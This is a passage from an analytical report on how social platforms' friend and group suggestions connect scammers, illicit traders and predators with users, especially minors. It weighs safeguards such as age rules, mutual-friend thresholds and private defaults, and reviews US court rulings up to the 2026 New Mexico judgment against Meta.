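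Avaaz came closest to testing group suggestions. Its researchers spent two days in December 2021 searching for animals such as tigers and pangolins, then recorded the groups that Facebook suggested in January. Of the suggestions about animals, 76% were for groups with at least one animal-sale post. This figure does not measure how many of a user's suggestions concern animals. Avaaz warned that Facebook could draw in people with only a casual interest in wildlife, but its researchers had searched for "rhino horn + for sale". A second set of accounts that had only looked at ordinary wildlife photographs would have tested that claim.

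Gray and Haysom's 78% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes adverts that the monitors saw inside groups. Groups contained 12,389 of the 12,782 adverts, and the figure doesn't show how the monitors found those groups.

The 114 adverts are better evidence of promotion by Facebook, although some may have been paid advertising. An infographic in the same report gives 542 recommendations on Facebook, but according to the text that number covers several platforms, including Instagram. The 0.7% may understate the importance of suggestions. For example, a suggestion could lead a monitor to join a group and later see 50 adverts there, without any of them counting as recommended.

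### Rented driver accounts

In April 2025 the Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* identified 80 groups, with more than 800,000 members, for buying and renting driver accounts on Uber, DoorDash and similar services. Someone who rents an account can carry passengers under another person's name without going through the company's usual checks. In 2022 the organisation had also found more than 100 groups trading in Facebook business accounts, according to E-Commerce Times' *Watchdog Finds Flourishing Black Market on Facebook for Fraudulent Ad Accounts*. Buyers can use those accounts to advertise scams.

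According to Fortune (2025), Facebook said it was reviewing the report on driver accounts and would remove anything that broke its rules. At least 73 of the 80 groups were still active when the report came out. According to US Senator Marsha Blackburn in *On Facebook, a black market for illegal aliens is growing*, Facebook later removed a group with 22,000 members, while similar ones stayed up.

The clearest evidence that Facebook helped in this case comes from its search suggestions. When a CNN reporter typed "uber ac" into the search bar, Facebook first suggested "uber accounts for rent". Someone looking for their own Uber account could have learned about the market this way.

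### Search, shared links and suggestions

None of these investigations measured how many members joined because of a suggestion. Talos, Krebs, Paul and Avaaz all began by searching, and often found what they were looking for within minutes or hours. A buyer who knows the right search terms could do the same. Suggestions probably matter more for finding a second or third group, especially one whose name doesn't indicate what it trades, and for people who don't know the traders' code words.

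Shared links and invitations can bring in many people at once without the platform's suggestions. Most members of the Stop the Steal groups joined through invitations, but a card seller has less reason to invite friends than a political activist does. Facebook has calculated what share of joins to extremist groups came from its recommendation tools, and could use its records to do the same for groups it has closed for fraud.

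Several of the investigations also involved the same people, which makes them less independent than they may appear. Paul co-directed the ATHAR Project, wrote the Alliance's wildlife study and, by 2020, also directed the Tech Transparency Project. Experts from the Alliance checked the posts that Avaaz found. The overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and Talos and Which? noticed similar suggestions separately. But these organisations were looking for failures by Facebook, and would have had little reason to publish a test in which the suggestions were harmless.

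### Why closed groups come back

Suppose an illegal market has 20 groups and each trader belongs to three of them, chosen at random. If the platform closes 10 groups, only about 11% of traders lose all three of theirs. Even if it closes 18, about 28% of traders still belong to at least one of the remaining two.

Those traders can start a new group and tell others about it. As others join, the new group shares more members with the surviving groups, and the system starts suggesting it to the rest of their members. Traders who lost all their groups may also see it if their friends have joined. The platform's suggestions are then rebuilding the market while its moderators are still closing the old groups.

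Removing only the smaller parts of a market is particularly unhelpful. Of the 473 wildlife Pages in Paul's study, 146 had disappeared by October 2020, but those that remained had 90% of the likes. Only 23 of the 281 groups had disappeared. Paul's team couldn't tell whether Facebook or the owners had removed them.

To remove a whole cluster of groups, a platform has to find them all before it closes any, including private groups and those in languages its moderators cover poorly. Its own suggestions can help. Big Cat Rescue's *Facebook and Illegal Wildlife Trade* advises investigators to start from one group and use "Suggested Groups" to map the rest of the network. The platform can do this more thoroughly because it can see every group's full membership.

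The platform also has to deal with the people who run the groups. The ATHAR Project counted 488 administrators across its 95 groups, 23 of whom managed four or more. Checking everything those 23 people managed would quickly reveal connections among many of the groups, but banning only them would leave the other 465 administrators free to continue. Closing groups can destroy evidence. Paul told Quartz that Facebook typically deleted antiquities groups instead of preserving material that prosecutors could use.

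Finally, the platform has to recognise groups that replace the ones it closes. If 300 of a new group's first 400 members came from a group that it closed last week, the platform should check the new group immediately, whatever its name, and shouldn't suggest it to anyone until then. Some of these groups will be harmless, since parrot owners who lose a group full of illegal sales may start a new one without them.

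Between January and May 2021, Facebook removed more than 1,953 wildlife-trade groups in Indonesia and the Philippines, using monitoring data from the conservation organisation TRAFFIC (2021). In March 2026, Meta closed nine more Indonesian groups after journalists reported them, according to ovr.news' *Facebook Closes Groups After Wildlife Trade Report* (2026). Some had been active for over five years, so they had apparently stayed up through the 2021 removals.

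Meta's latest operations against scammers are much larger. In September 2026 it announced action against 3.7 million scammers' accounts and said Singapore's police were helping it "dismantle entire ecosystems of scammers", according to AFP's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026). In *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026), published in October, Meta announced a separate operation with 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries against West African scam networks. That operation removed more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups, according to NigerianEye's *Meta removes 3.7m accounts in crackdown on West African scam networks* (2026). The two totals may overlap.

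Working with other companies makes it harder for a network to regroup on another platform. But a count of removals can rise because the same scammers keep opening new accounts, so a count of the scammers who were active again a month later would be more informative.

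## Ways to stop harmful suggestions, and how well they work

Platforms can remove scammers and predators after they have found people, or avoid introducing them in the first place. Some safeguards require the platform to judge whether a person is dangerous, which is hard to get right. Others need only a date of birth or a count of mutual friends, but they also block many harmless introductions.

### Leaving out accounts that a classifier flags

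A platform can use a program called a classifier to estimate, usually from past behaviour, whether an account belongs to a category such as likely predators. It can then leave flagged accounts out of everyone's suggestions, or only out of children's. Meta says it has kept suspicious adults out of teenagers' suggestions since 2021. In July 2025 it said it would also stop showing these adults recommendations for adult-run accounts that mainly feature children.

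Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million accounts, it flags 900 dangerous ones and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are dangerous.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the platform does with the flagged accounts. Deleting them all would remove almost 10,000 innocent people. Leaving them out of children's suggestions would barely affect most of those people, because few adults need a platform to introduce them to children they don't know. The platform could therefore flag far more accounts if it only left them out of children's suggestions. If it caught 99% of dangerous accounts by wrongly flagging 10% of the others, it would miss only 10 dangerous accounts, although about 99% of the flagged accounts would be harmless.

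The missed accounts matter more on a platform as large as Instagram. Meta estimated in 2019 that 3.5 million profiles were having inappropriate interactions with children through direct messages. A classifier that missed a tenth of them would leave 350,000 undetected. These would probably include many of the most careful offenders, and people who had just opened an account and had little behaviour to judge.

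### Barring certain pairs

An eligibility rule could stop a platform from suggesting minors and unconnected adults to each other. The rule doesn't require judging whether an adult is dangerous, so it also applies to careful offenders whom a classifier would miss. In August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta not to recommend minors' accounts to unconnected adults in that state.

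The rule also blocks harmless links beyond those between children and their relatives. In a school class of 30 where 15 pupils have turned 18, it bars 225 of the 435 possible pairs. A platform could make an exception for people less than two years apart in age, but it could then still suggest 17-year-olds to a 19-year-old offender.

A larger problem is that platforms often don't know how old people are. Meta's internal estimates of the share of teenagers registered as adults ranged from 30% to 60%, according to *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, the school districts' court filing. A rule based on registered ages would leave these teenagers unprotected. It would also stop the platform from suggesting them to classmates who gave their real age.

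Meta can try to predict ages from behaviour, but in February 2022 it had 216 million users whose predicted age was "unknown", according to the filing. A strict rule would leave these users with no suggestions, because the platform couldn't suggest them to adults, as they might be minors, or to minors, as they might be adults. A looser rule would allow some dangerous pairs.

Adults can also pretend to be children. Meta knew that groomers regularly did this, and an employee wrote that its age models were "totally blind" to it. The New Mexico court found that people near 18 could usually prove their age easily, for example with a driving licence, while those near 13 often have no documents that would do so. An adult who claims to be 14 is therefore claiming an age that real 14-year-olds may have trouble proving.

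Eligibility rules can also stop a platform from suggesting two people to each other if one has blocked the other, or if both are suspected offenders. But a block only helps if it happens on the platform. Flora's harasser contacted her by text message, so Facebook may have had no block to act on when it suggested her to him.

### Requiring several mutual friends

A platform can also suggest two people to each other only if they have a minimum number of friends in common, such as three. It already has the data to do this and doesn't need to know anyone's age.

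Snap announced in January 2022 that Snapchat would show under-18s in Quick Add only to people who shared a certain number of friends with them. In September 2023 it said it would raise the requirement, depending on how many friends a user had.

Such a rule makes an offender's start harder. Consider again a school with 400 pupils, each friends with 100 of the others, and a stranger who persuades some of them to accept his friend requests. If friendships are spread evenly, the number of remaining pupils the platform could suggest to him is roughly:

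| Pupils who have accepted him | With one mutual friend required | With three required |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 230 | 6 |
| 10 | 368 | 186 |
| 20 | 379 | 346 |

The stricter requirement blocks almost everyone after three acceptances but makes little difference after 20. It would fail sooner in a real school, because pupils have circles of friends. If the first three pupils to accept him all belong to one circle, he may immediately meet the requirement for the rest of that circle.

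The requirement does even less against a closed cluster of extremists, where a newcomer who befriends three members shares three friends with every other member. People also often share friends with abusers they know. The requirement could remove some of the most helpful suggestions too, because someone with a rare illness may share no friends with other patients.

### Limiting new accounts

Platforms can limit how many friend requests a new account sends, or keep it out of other people's suggestions for its first few weeks. Both measures need only the account's age and a record of its activity. They slow down people who open another account after a suspension, and give the platform time to collect activity for a classifier to analyze.

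Patient offenders can wait out limits on new accounts, and others can buy or rent an established account. A limit of 20 requests a day would still allow 600 a month. Limits work better if the platform also looks at how people respond to the requests. Rejected friend requests would have exposed many of the Stop the Steal super-inviters. A platform could, for example, pause an account's requests after 15 of its first 20 were rejected.

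But new users also have the most to gain from suggestions. A teenager who has just changed schools may send many requests in the first week, and some classmates will ignore them. A limit on requests to people with no mutual friends would affect this teenager less than a limit on all requests.

### Asking both people first

A friend request needs the other person's consent, but by then the platform has already shown that person's name and photo, which was enough to harm Flora. A platform could ask people beforehand whether it may suggest them, and to whom. Flora might have agreed to suggestions based on her school but refused those based on her phone number.

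Letting users choose whether they are suggested requires no predictions, but the result depends heavily on the default. Only 0.08% of young users had turned on an Instagram tool for limiting comments and messages from strangers, according to the filing. If a platform suggests everyone who hasn't objected, few people will be protected. If it requires both people in a pair to have agreed, and 10% of users agree, 1% of possible pairs will qualify.

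Consent also works poorly when one person is lying. A child may agree to meet other football fans without knowing that one of them is a 40-year-old man posing as a teenager. Consent doesn't keep a card seller away from a buyer either, because both will agree to connect.

### Private accounts for teenagers

The owner of a private Instagram account has to approve each new follower, and only approved followers can see its posts. Making teenagers' accounts private by default protects those who never open the settings menu. But Instagram may still suggest their accounts to strangers, who can send a follow request.

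Meta considered private defaults several times before adopting them, according to the filing. In autumn 2019, its researchers interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and almost all thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended private defaults for all teenagers. Meta then asked its growth team how the change would affect use of the platform, and the team answered that it would "likely smash engagement". Meta put the issue off.

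Researchers returned to the idea of private defaults in March 2020. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year with private defaults. In April, Meta decided against new default settings. The school districts say Meta knew that private defaults would have eliminated 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages.

On these estimates, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions a year for every monthly user it lost. But both numbers are forecasts, and the filing doesn't explain how Meta defined "unwanted". The school districts multiply the 5.4 million by 365 and call the result 1.9 billion interactions "between adults and minors". But they don't mention adults when they describe the daily figure, so that figure may include spam and messages from other teenagers. It also doesn't show how many of the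 interactions began with a suggestion.

In an internal note, Meta's researchers defended keeping the existing settings because restricting tags, mentions and messages from strangers would prevent "an important way that new users form positive connections". This is a real drawback, especially for isolated teenagers. However, the school districts say Meta's leadership had already made the decision and asked the researchers to justify it. One of the researchers privately thought Meta should "man up and default people".

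By August 2020 the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all wanted to launch private defaults. Only the growth team recommended against launching them then, and it predicted that they would reduce daily teenage users by 2.2% in five years. Meta again decided not to launch them.

In March 2021 Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. That year it also introduced a weaker form of the private default, which covered only new users under 16. The sign-up screen asked them to choose a public or private account, with "private" already selected. One employee complained of a "terrible impact on teen engagement" and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics".

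If the employee was right, this is evidence against the forecast of 5.4 million. But the 2021 version left out existing users, older teenagers and anyone who had given a false age, so a small effect would not be surprising. In a Meta survey that July, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Most of them may have joined before the new default, so the survey doesn't show how well the default worked.

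The messaging restriction had gaps too. In February 2022 Meta found that half of the message requests teenagers received still came from adults. The restriction did not cover users whose age Meta couldn't predict. It also let through requests from people with no stated age, and from people outside the United States who merely said they were teenagers.

In September 2024, Meta announced Instagram Teen Accounts, which extended private defaults to existing teenage users. The school districts say the defaults covered all teenagers by the end of that year, but Meta says they cover everyone under 16 and only new accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to make their accounts public.

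Meta has accused its opponents of quoting its records selectively. At a separate trial brought by four states in August 2026, it rejected the claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety (Ortutay, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, 2026). Its lawyer Paul Schmidt argued that Meta had recognised that people could struggle with social media and had "tried to come up with tools to help them" (AFP, *Meta safety tools 'designed to fail', former employee tells landmark US trial*, 2026).

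The New Mexico court found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to protections for adolescents during the lawsuit. But Meta waited until 2024 to protect existing teenage users with a default its researcher had recommended in 2019.

### Tests of Teen Accounts

In April 2025 the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation (2025) reported a test of the new accounts. Its researchers registered fictional teenagers by entering a date of birth, with no further check. Instagram immediately suggested adults' accounts to them and later encouraged them to connect with more strangers.

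Arturo Bejar, the former Meta engineering director who testified in New Mexico, ran a broader test with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group, published in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). They created test accounts representing teenagers, parents and adults who might target children, and used them to test 47 of the safety features Meta had announced. Bejar ran an initial round in March 2025, and the full team followed in June and July.

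Of the 47 features rated, 30 were red (64%), 9 yellow and 8 green. Red features were no longer available, or users could get around them in less than three minutes. Yellow features worked with serious limitations, and green ones worked as described. Of the 24 features concerning unwanted contact and bullying, 13 were red.

The 64% figure is a poor measure of how safe teenagers are, and the individual findings are more useful. The figure gives a reminder to take a break the same weight as a barrier against messages from adult strangers, and it counts features that Meta may have replaced with better ones.

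In a test in March, an adult could start a private chat with a teenager by commenting on their Story, a temporary post, even if the teenager didn't follow the adult. Meta had announced four years earlier that adults couldn't do this. It fixed the fault by April, but the conversations started during the test stayed open.

Instagram also kept suggesting adult strangers to the teenagers, including people in other countries. If a teenager followed one of these adults, the adult could then message them. Some follow requests from adult strangers came with a warning, but Instagram showed no warning when it suggested such adults. A teenager might reasonably conclude that the suggested adults were safer.

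These suggestions show that Instagram had no general rule against suggesting unconnected adults to minors. They don't necessarily break Meta's promise, which covers only adults the company considers suspicious. To find out whether Instagram also suggests minors to adults, researchers would need to check what adult test accounts see.

The team found that blocking one route could leave another open. In 2023, a search for "gymnastics" led to accounts of young children that had predatory comments. By July 2025 it no longer did, but Instagram's search box suggested a longer phrase that led to similar accounts. A platform that stops suggesting two accounts to each other as friends therefore also has to check its search suggestions, group suggestions and lists of similar accounts.

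Meta said the report misrepresented its work on teen safety, according to TribLive, and called the findings "dangerously speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer. That description is fair for one passage, in which Fairplay suggests, without supporting data, that tens or even hundreds of thousands of risky interactions may have taken place before Meta fixed the messaging fault. But the testers recorded Instagram suggesting an adult stranger to a teenager's account, so that finding isn't speculative.

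Bejar has testified against Meta, and Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the report's political recommendations. By its own account, the report does not measure how often teenagers experience harm.

In April 2025, Meta said it had begun using AI in the United States to find teenagers who had registered as adults and move them into Teen Accounts. This could make every rule based on age more effective, but judging how well it works would require knowing how many of these teenagers Meta still misses.

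### What a good audit measures

Auditors can use test accounts to show that a platform breaks its own rule, but they need its internal records to measure how often. They should first measure the share of suggestions that create harmful pairs, using a definition of "harmful" that they set in advance. If 1 suggestion in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. Auditors therefore need to examine extra suggestions from risky categories, such as adults paired with minors, and then adjust the estimated share for the oversampling.

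They also need to follow what happens after the suggestion. The table uses invented numbers for a platform that starts requiring three mutual friends before it suggests a teenager to an adult.

| In one month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions of teenagers to dangerous adults | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Suggestions that lead to an accepted request | 20,000 (2%) | 16,000 (4%) |
| Accepted links followed by sexual messages within 90 days | 2,000 | 1,600 |

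The platform could truthfully announce that it had cut dangerous suggestions by 60%, even though links followed by sexual messages fell by only 20%. The remaining suggestions all come with mutual friends, which makes teenagers more likely to trust them.

User reports are a poor way to count later harm. Meta estimated that fewer than 1% of people who had a harmful experience on Instagram reported it, according to Fairplay. In another study of Teen Accounts, 56% of teenage users said they hadn't reported harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now", according to Time. Meta dismissed that study as unhelpful. Regular surveys would catch some of the harm that reports miss. Fairplay recommends asking Meta how many conversations take place between teenagers and adults they don't follow.

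Even these measures can't show how much harm a safeguard prevents, because an offender who no longer sees a child in his suggestions may find her through search. To measure that, the platform has to withhold the suggestions from a random selection of users and compare unwanted contact by every route between those users and the rest. It should select whole schools or towns rather than individual users, since an offender who can't see one pupil may approach her classmate.

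It would be wrong to leave some children unprotected for long just to obtain a comparison. A platform could instead introduce the rule at every school over two months, in random order, and compare schools that already have it with those still waiting. Two months may be too short to detect rare abuse, but it should be long enough to measure changes in friend requests and messages from adult strangers.

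## Courts and regulators on suggested connections

When Facebook suggests someone as a friend, it shows a name and photo that the person supplied but didn't ask Facebook to show to that particular stranger. US courts have had to decide whether suggesting a person is the platform's own act or just a way of publishing what its users provided. They often decide a lawsuit on this question before considering what the platform knew or what harm its suggestion did.

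Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, says that no online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, for example, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. The law does not protect a company from claims about its own statements or conduct.

### Force v. Facebook

In July 2019 the federal appeals court in New York ruled on friend and group suggestions in *Force v. Facebook*. The plaintiffs were American victims of attacks in Israel by the Palestinian group Hamas, and relatives of people killed in them. They argued that Facebook had helped Hamas by hosting its members' accounts and by suggesting friends, groups and posts that brought its supporters together.

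Two of the three judges held that Section 230 protected Facebook. They reasoned that publishers have always influenced who sees what, for instance by choosing which stories go on the front page. In their view, any arrangement of other people's material connects writers with readers, and a company doesn't stop being a publisher because it matches them well. They also thought that Facebook had added nothing of its own to Hamas's posts, since its algorithms treated them like anyone else's.

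Chief Judge Robert Katzmann agreed that the victims could not sue Facebook for failing to remove posts, but he dissented on the suggestions. He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything two authors have written, phones one to say they would get along, and passes on the other's photo and contact details. The acquaintance is acting as a matchmaker, but few people would call him the publisher of the second author's books. In Katzmann's view, a suggestion conveys Facebook's own message that the user will probably like this person or group, and it helps build a social network that did not exist before.

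The point about networks is stronger for suggested people than for suggested posts, because an accepted friend request opens a private channel between two people. A newspaper doesn't open one between a reader and the person in a front-page story. The majority was also reasonably worried, since almost every website sorts other people's material, and search engines would face legal risk if all sorting counted as the company's own speech. Courts could avoid much of that problem by treating introductions between people differently from ranking posts.

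The Supreme Court declined to hear *Force v. Facebook* in 2020. In 2023 it considered YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but sent the case back without deciding what Section 230 covers. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it held that platforms had not knowingly assisted a terrorist attack just by hosting ISIS content and running recommendation algorithms that treated it like any other content. The victims in *Force* might therefore have lost under anti-terrorism law even if Katzmann had persuaded his colleagues.

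Another appeals court divided over group suggestions in 2025. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 attack on a Black church in Charleston argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped radicalise the killer. The majority held that Section 230 barred her claims, and the court also found the link between Facebook and the murders too weak. Judge Allison Rushing agreed that Section 230 covered the ranking of posts, but thought it did not protect Facebook's own recommendations to join extremist groups.

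### Dyroff v. Ultimate Software

Three weeks after *Force*, the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled on a website's group recommendations. Wesley Greer had asked on Experience Project, an anonymous social site, where he could buy heroin in Jacksonville, Florida. The site let users form groups on almost any subject, recommended other groups based on their posts, and emailed them about new replies. Greer made contact through the site with a dealer, who sold him heroin containing fentanyl. He died in August 2015.

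His mother, Kristanalea Dyroff, sued the site's owner, Ultimate Software. She argued that it had steered users towards drug groups and failed to warn her son about the dealer. The court rejected both claims. It regarded the recommendations and emails as tools that helped users communicate, not as content in their own right. Because the site used the same tools whatever a group discussed, the court concluded that it had not helped create the dealer's posts or added to the danger.

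This reasoning depends heavily on the tools being neutral. A system that ignores what groups discuss can still lead heroin users to heroin groups. The company may not intend that result, but after enough complaints it almost certainly knows about it. *Dyroff* was also a poor test of group recommendations, because Greer had asked for heroin himself and might have reached the same dealer without a recommendation.

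### A.M. v. Omegle

Omegle was a website that paired strangers at random for text or video chats. In 2014 it paired an 11-year-old girl, known in court as A.M., with a man in his late thirties. He coerced her into sending him sexual images for about three years, and made her go back to Omegle to find other children for him.

In July 2022 Judge Michael Mosman, of the federal court in Oregon, let the plaintiff's claims about Omegle's design go ahead. He asked whether Omegle could have met its alleged duty without reviewing or removing anything users wrote. It could have, by not pairing children with adults. The pairing she complained about happened before either user had typed anything.

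An eligibility rule for friend suggestions would also take effect before any contact, so the same reasoning could apply to People You May Know. But A.M. had an easier case against Omegle, which put her straight into a conversation without showing her a profile written by someone else. A friend suggestion displays another user's information and leaves both people to decide whether to connect, which makes it look more like publishing.

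Omegle settled with A.M. and shut down in November 2023, so no appeals court reviewed Mosman's decision. Other rulings conflict with it. Six months before Mosman ruled, a federal court in Florida dismissed claims against Omegle by the family of another 11-year-old, treating the random pairing as protected by Section 230.

In February 2025, the Ninth Circuit, which had decided *Dyroff* and whose rulings bind federal judges in Oregon, ruled in *Doe v. Grindr*. The plaintiff had joined the dating app Grindr at 15 by claiming to be an adult, and the app matched him with four men who raped him. The court held that Section 230 barred imposing a duty to suppress matches between adults and children, because that duty would make Grindr liable for what its users communicated. A plaintiff like A.M. would probably now find it much harder to win in the Ninth Circuit.

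State courts have sometimes been more receptive. Snapchat executives had told bereaved parents, including Devin Norring's mother, that Section 230 prevented them from suing. In January 2024 a Los Angeles judge allowed dozens of families in a similar position to proceed with claims about the app's design. The families blamed Quick Add, among other features, for connecting young people with drug dealers.

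### The New Mexico verdict and fund

The most detailed ruling on suggested connections is the judgment against Meta that Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court issued on 6 August 2026. It followed two trials. In the first, from February to March, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting the risks of its platforms. In the second, in May, Biedscheid decided whether those platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public.

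The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Biedscheid had told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The verdict is therefore about what Meta told the public. A company that had frankly described equally dangerous friend suggestions might have owed nothing under this law.

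In the nuisance case, Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but should not close down. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta in his ruling, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for repairing the damage. This includes $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening young people, and $33 million for education and prevention. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years because a longer one would pay for harms that don't yet exist. He also reduced the amount because other companies, including Snapchat and TikTok, shared responsibility.

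### How the judge dealt with Section 230

The state had prepared for a Section 230 defence. In slides about the case, the New Mexico Department of Justice says it built the case on Meta's own illegal conduct, "not content moderation". Judge Biedscheid agreed that the claim was about the effects of Meta's designs and features, and ruled that Section 230 did not apply.

He found no binding precedent and relied on three cases from other states. The first was about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. In the second, Nevada accused TikTok of designing its app to keep children using it as long as possible. The third, *Anderson v. TikTok*, was about an algorithm that promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it.

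Unlike these cases, *Force*, *Dyroff* and *Grindr* were at least partly about introducing people to each other, and the platform won all three. Biedscheid did not discuss them, and they don't bind a New Mexico court. But Meta will probably rely on them on appeal, and the state will need a better answer than the speed-filter case. Katzmann's dissent in *Force* may be the best one available.

### Why suggestions mattered, and why WhatsApp did not

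Biedscheid concluded that, in sextortion, grooming and similar exploitation, suggested connections between adults and adolescents cause "the most significant harm". The evidence before him included internal Meta records that linked suggestions to large numbers of such contacts. He cited no count of New Mexico cases that began with a suggestion. One expert estimated that 70,784 children in the state experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023, but that figure does not show how the children and offenders met.

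The orders leave out WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service, because Biedscheid found that the risks came mainly from recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. WhatsApp does not recommend people to know or follow. A New Mexico psychiatrist had testified that social media, including WhatsApp, allowed predators from anywhere to target children, but Biedscheid concluded that the privacy encryption gives ordinary users outweighed the remaining danger. An offender can still move a conversation from Instagram to WhatsApp, but the orders should make it harder for him to meet the child in the first place.

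### What Meta has to do

Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18, whether public or private, to an adult who isn't already connected to them. Adults may still search for a particular child by name or username. The orders protect minors who live in New Mexico and seem to apply wherever the adult lives.

Several other orders support this ban:

- Instagram accounts of under-18s must be private by default, and Meta may not recommend private accounts of minors to anyone.
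- On Facebook, minors' friends must by default be other minors.
- Unconnected adults may not message minors.
- A minor needs the consent of a parent or guardian to change these defaults, unless legally emancipated.
- If an adult sexually exploits a child, Meta must disable all of that adult's accounts and try to prevent new ones.

Biedscheid found that Meta recommended predators to children as well as children to predators, but his ban expressly covers only recommending children to predators. Instagram could still suggest an adult stranger to a 14-year-old. If she follows him, he may count as connected to her and be allowed to message her, since the judgment doesn't define "unconnected".

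The orders also depend on Meta knowing who is a minor. Biedscheid concluded that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act prevented him from making Meta collect more data from children to check their ages. He instead adopted Meta's own proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Under one of them, if Meta believes a user is under 18 but can't estimate an exact age, it must treat the user as a minor until the user proves otherwise.

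Biedscheid refused to appoint an independent monitor, although the state's announcement, *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*, calls these reforms "court-supervised". He will rely on Meta's own reports every six months and on any complaints the state brings. He also ordered Meta to keep its existing data access programmes for researchers, with university review boards deciding who qualifies. That could allow some outside checking, provided the data include suggestions.

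### The judge's refusal to change the algorithm

Biedscheid granted no relief concerning "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He found the state's requests vague and compared them to putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution. He also thought granting them would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because it would have changed how Meta displays posts.

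Taken literally, this refusal conflicts with the ban, because Meta cannot obey the ban without changing the rules about which accounts it may suggest, and those rules are part of the suggestion system's design. The two are easier to reconcile if the refusal covers only how Meta ranks the accounts and posts it may still show. Under that reading, Meta must keep minors out of unconnected adults' suggestions but can choose how, and the state can check the result with test accounts. An order to give well-being more weight in the ranking, as Arvind Narayanan had suggested at the trial, would have been much harder to check.

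The judge's view of Section 230 may not be consistent. He assumed that telling Meta which posts to display would treat it as a publisher, but telling it which people to suggest would not. A judge who agrees with Katzmann can make that distinction. But under the majority's reasoning in *Force*, a suggested profile is also information that a user provided, and choosing who sees it is part of publishing. An appeals court that took this view could strike down the ban.

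*Anderson* creates another difficulty for the state. The court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. But if Meta's friend suggestions are Meta's own expression, Meta can claim First Amendment protection for them. The state could answer that a row of suggested profiles expresses very little, and that protecting children from predators justifies a narrow restriction.

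In a related dispute over a California law on addictive feeds, a federal court concluded that Meta was unlikely to show that its feeds are expressive. Meta acknowledged this conclusion when it asked for the law to be put on hold during its appeal, according to MLex's *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal* (2026).

### Meta's appeal and the states' settlement

Meta plans to appeal the New Mexico ruling, according to *Meta to appeal $567M ruling in New Mexico child mental health case* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Biedscheid's orders last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta pays a bond. A bond would probably also delay Meta's obligations, which are tied to the same period. Without that delay, Meta's first compliance report is due on 31 December 2026.

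A larger federal case ended without a ruling on suggestions. The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the two sides announced a settlement, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day. Meta has six months to change its products and ten years to pay, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the changes are due around the end of February 2027. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

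The best-known terms limit when and how long teenagers can use the apps. These limits may reduce how many suggestions a teenager sees, but they don't change who is suggested. Meta says it will keep teenagers' accounts private by default and continue to restrict "potentially suspicious adults" from contacting them. The restriction covers only adults Meta has already identified as suspicious, whereas New Mexico's ban covers every unconnected adult.

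In *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine*, the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, welcomes the new protections but objects that they depend on what a company claims to know about each child's age. It wants companies whose systems reach many minors to prove that they are not using prohibited practices on them. This would be useful for friend suggestions, because a company could no longer use a mistake about a child's age as an excuse for introducing the child to adults.

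Florida rejected the settlement. Its attorney general called the payments "peanuts" and promised to see Meta at trial, according to Orlando Weekly. His statement was about addictive features, so a trial there might not deal much with suggested connections.

New Mexico sued Snap in September 2024. State investigators had created a Snapchat account for a fictional 14-year-old girl, and said the app then suggested accounts with sexually explicit names. Snap replied that the investigators had first sent friend requests to similar accounts. If so, the result is still worrying, but it shows only what Snapchat suggests to a child who has already sent such requests.

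After the Meta judgment, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called on state lawmakers and Congress to act, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026). Biedscheid had made a similar point about age checks and features such as infinite scroll, saying that he had authority over only one company and that strict rules for Meta alone might send teenagers to its competitors.

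### Ofcom's rules in the United Kingdom

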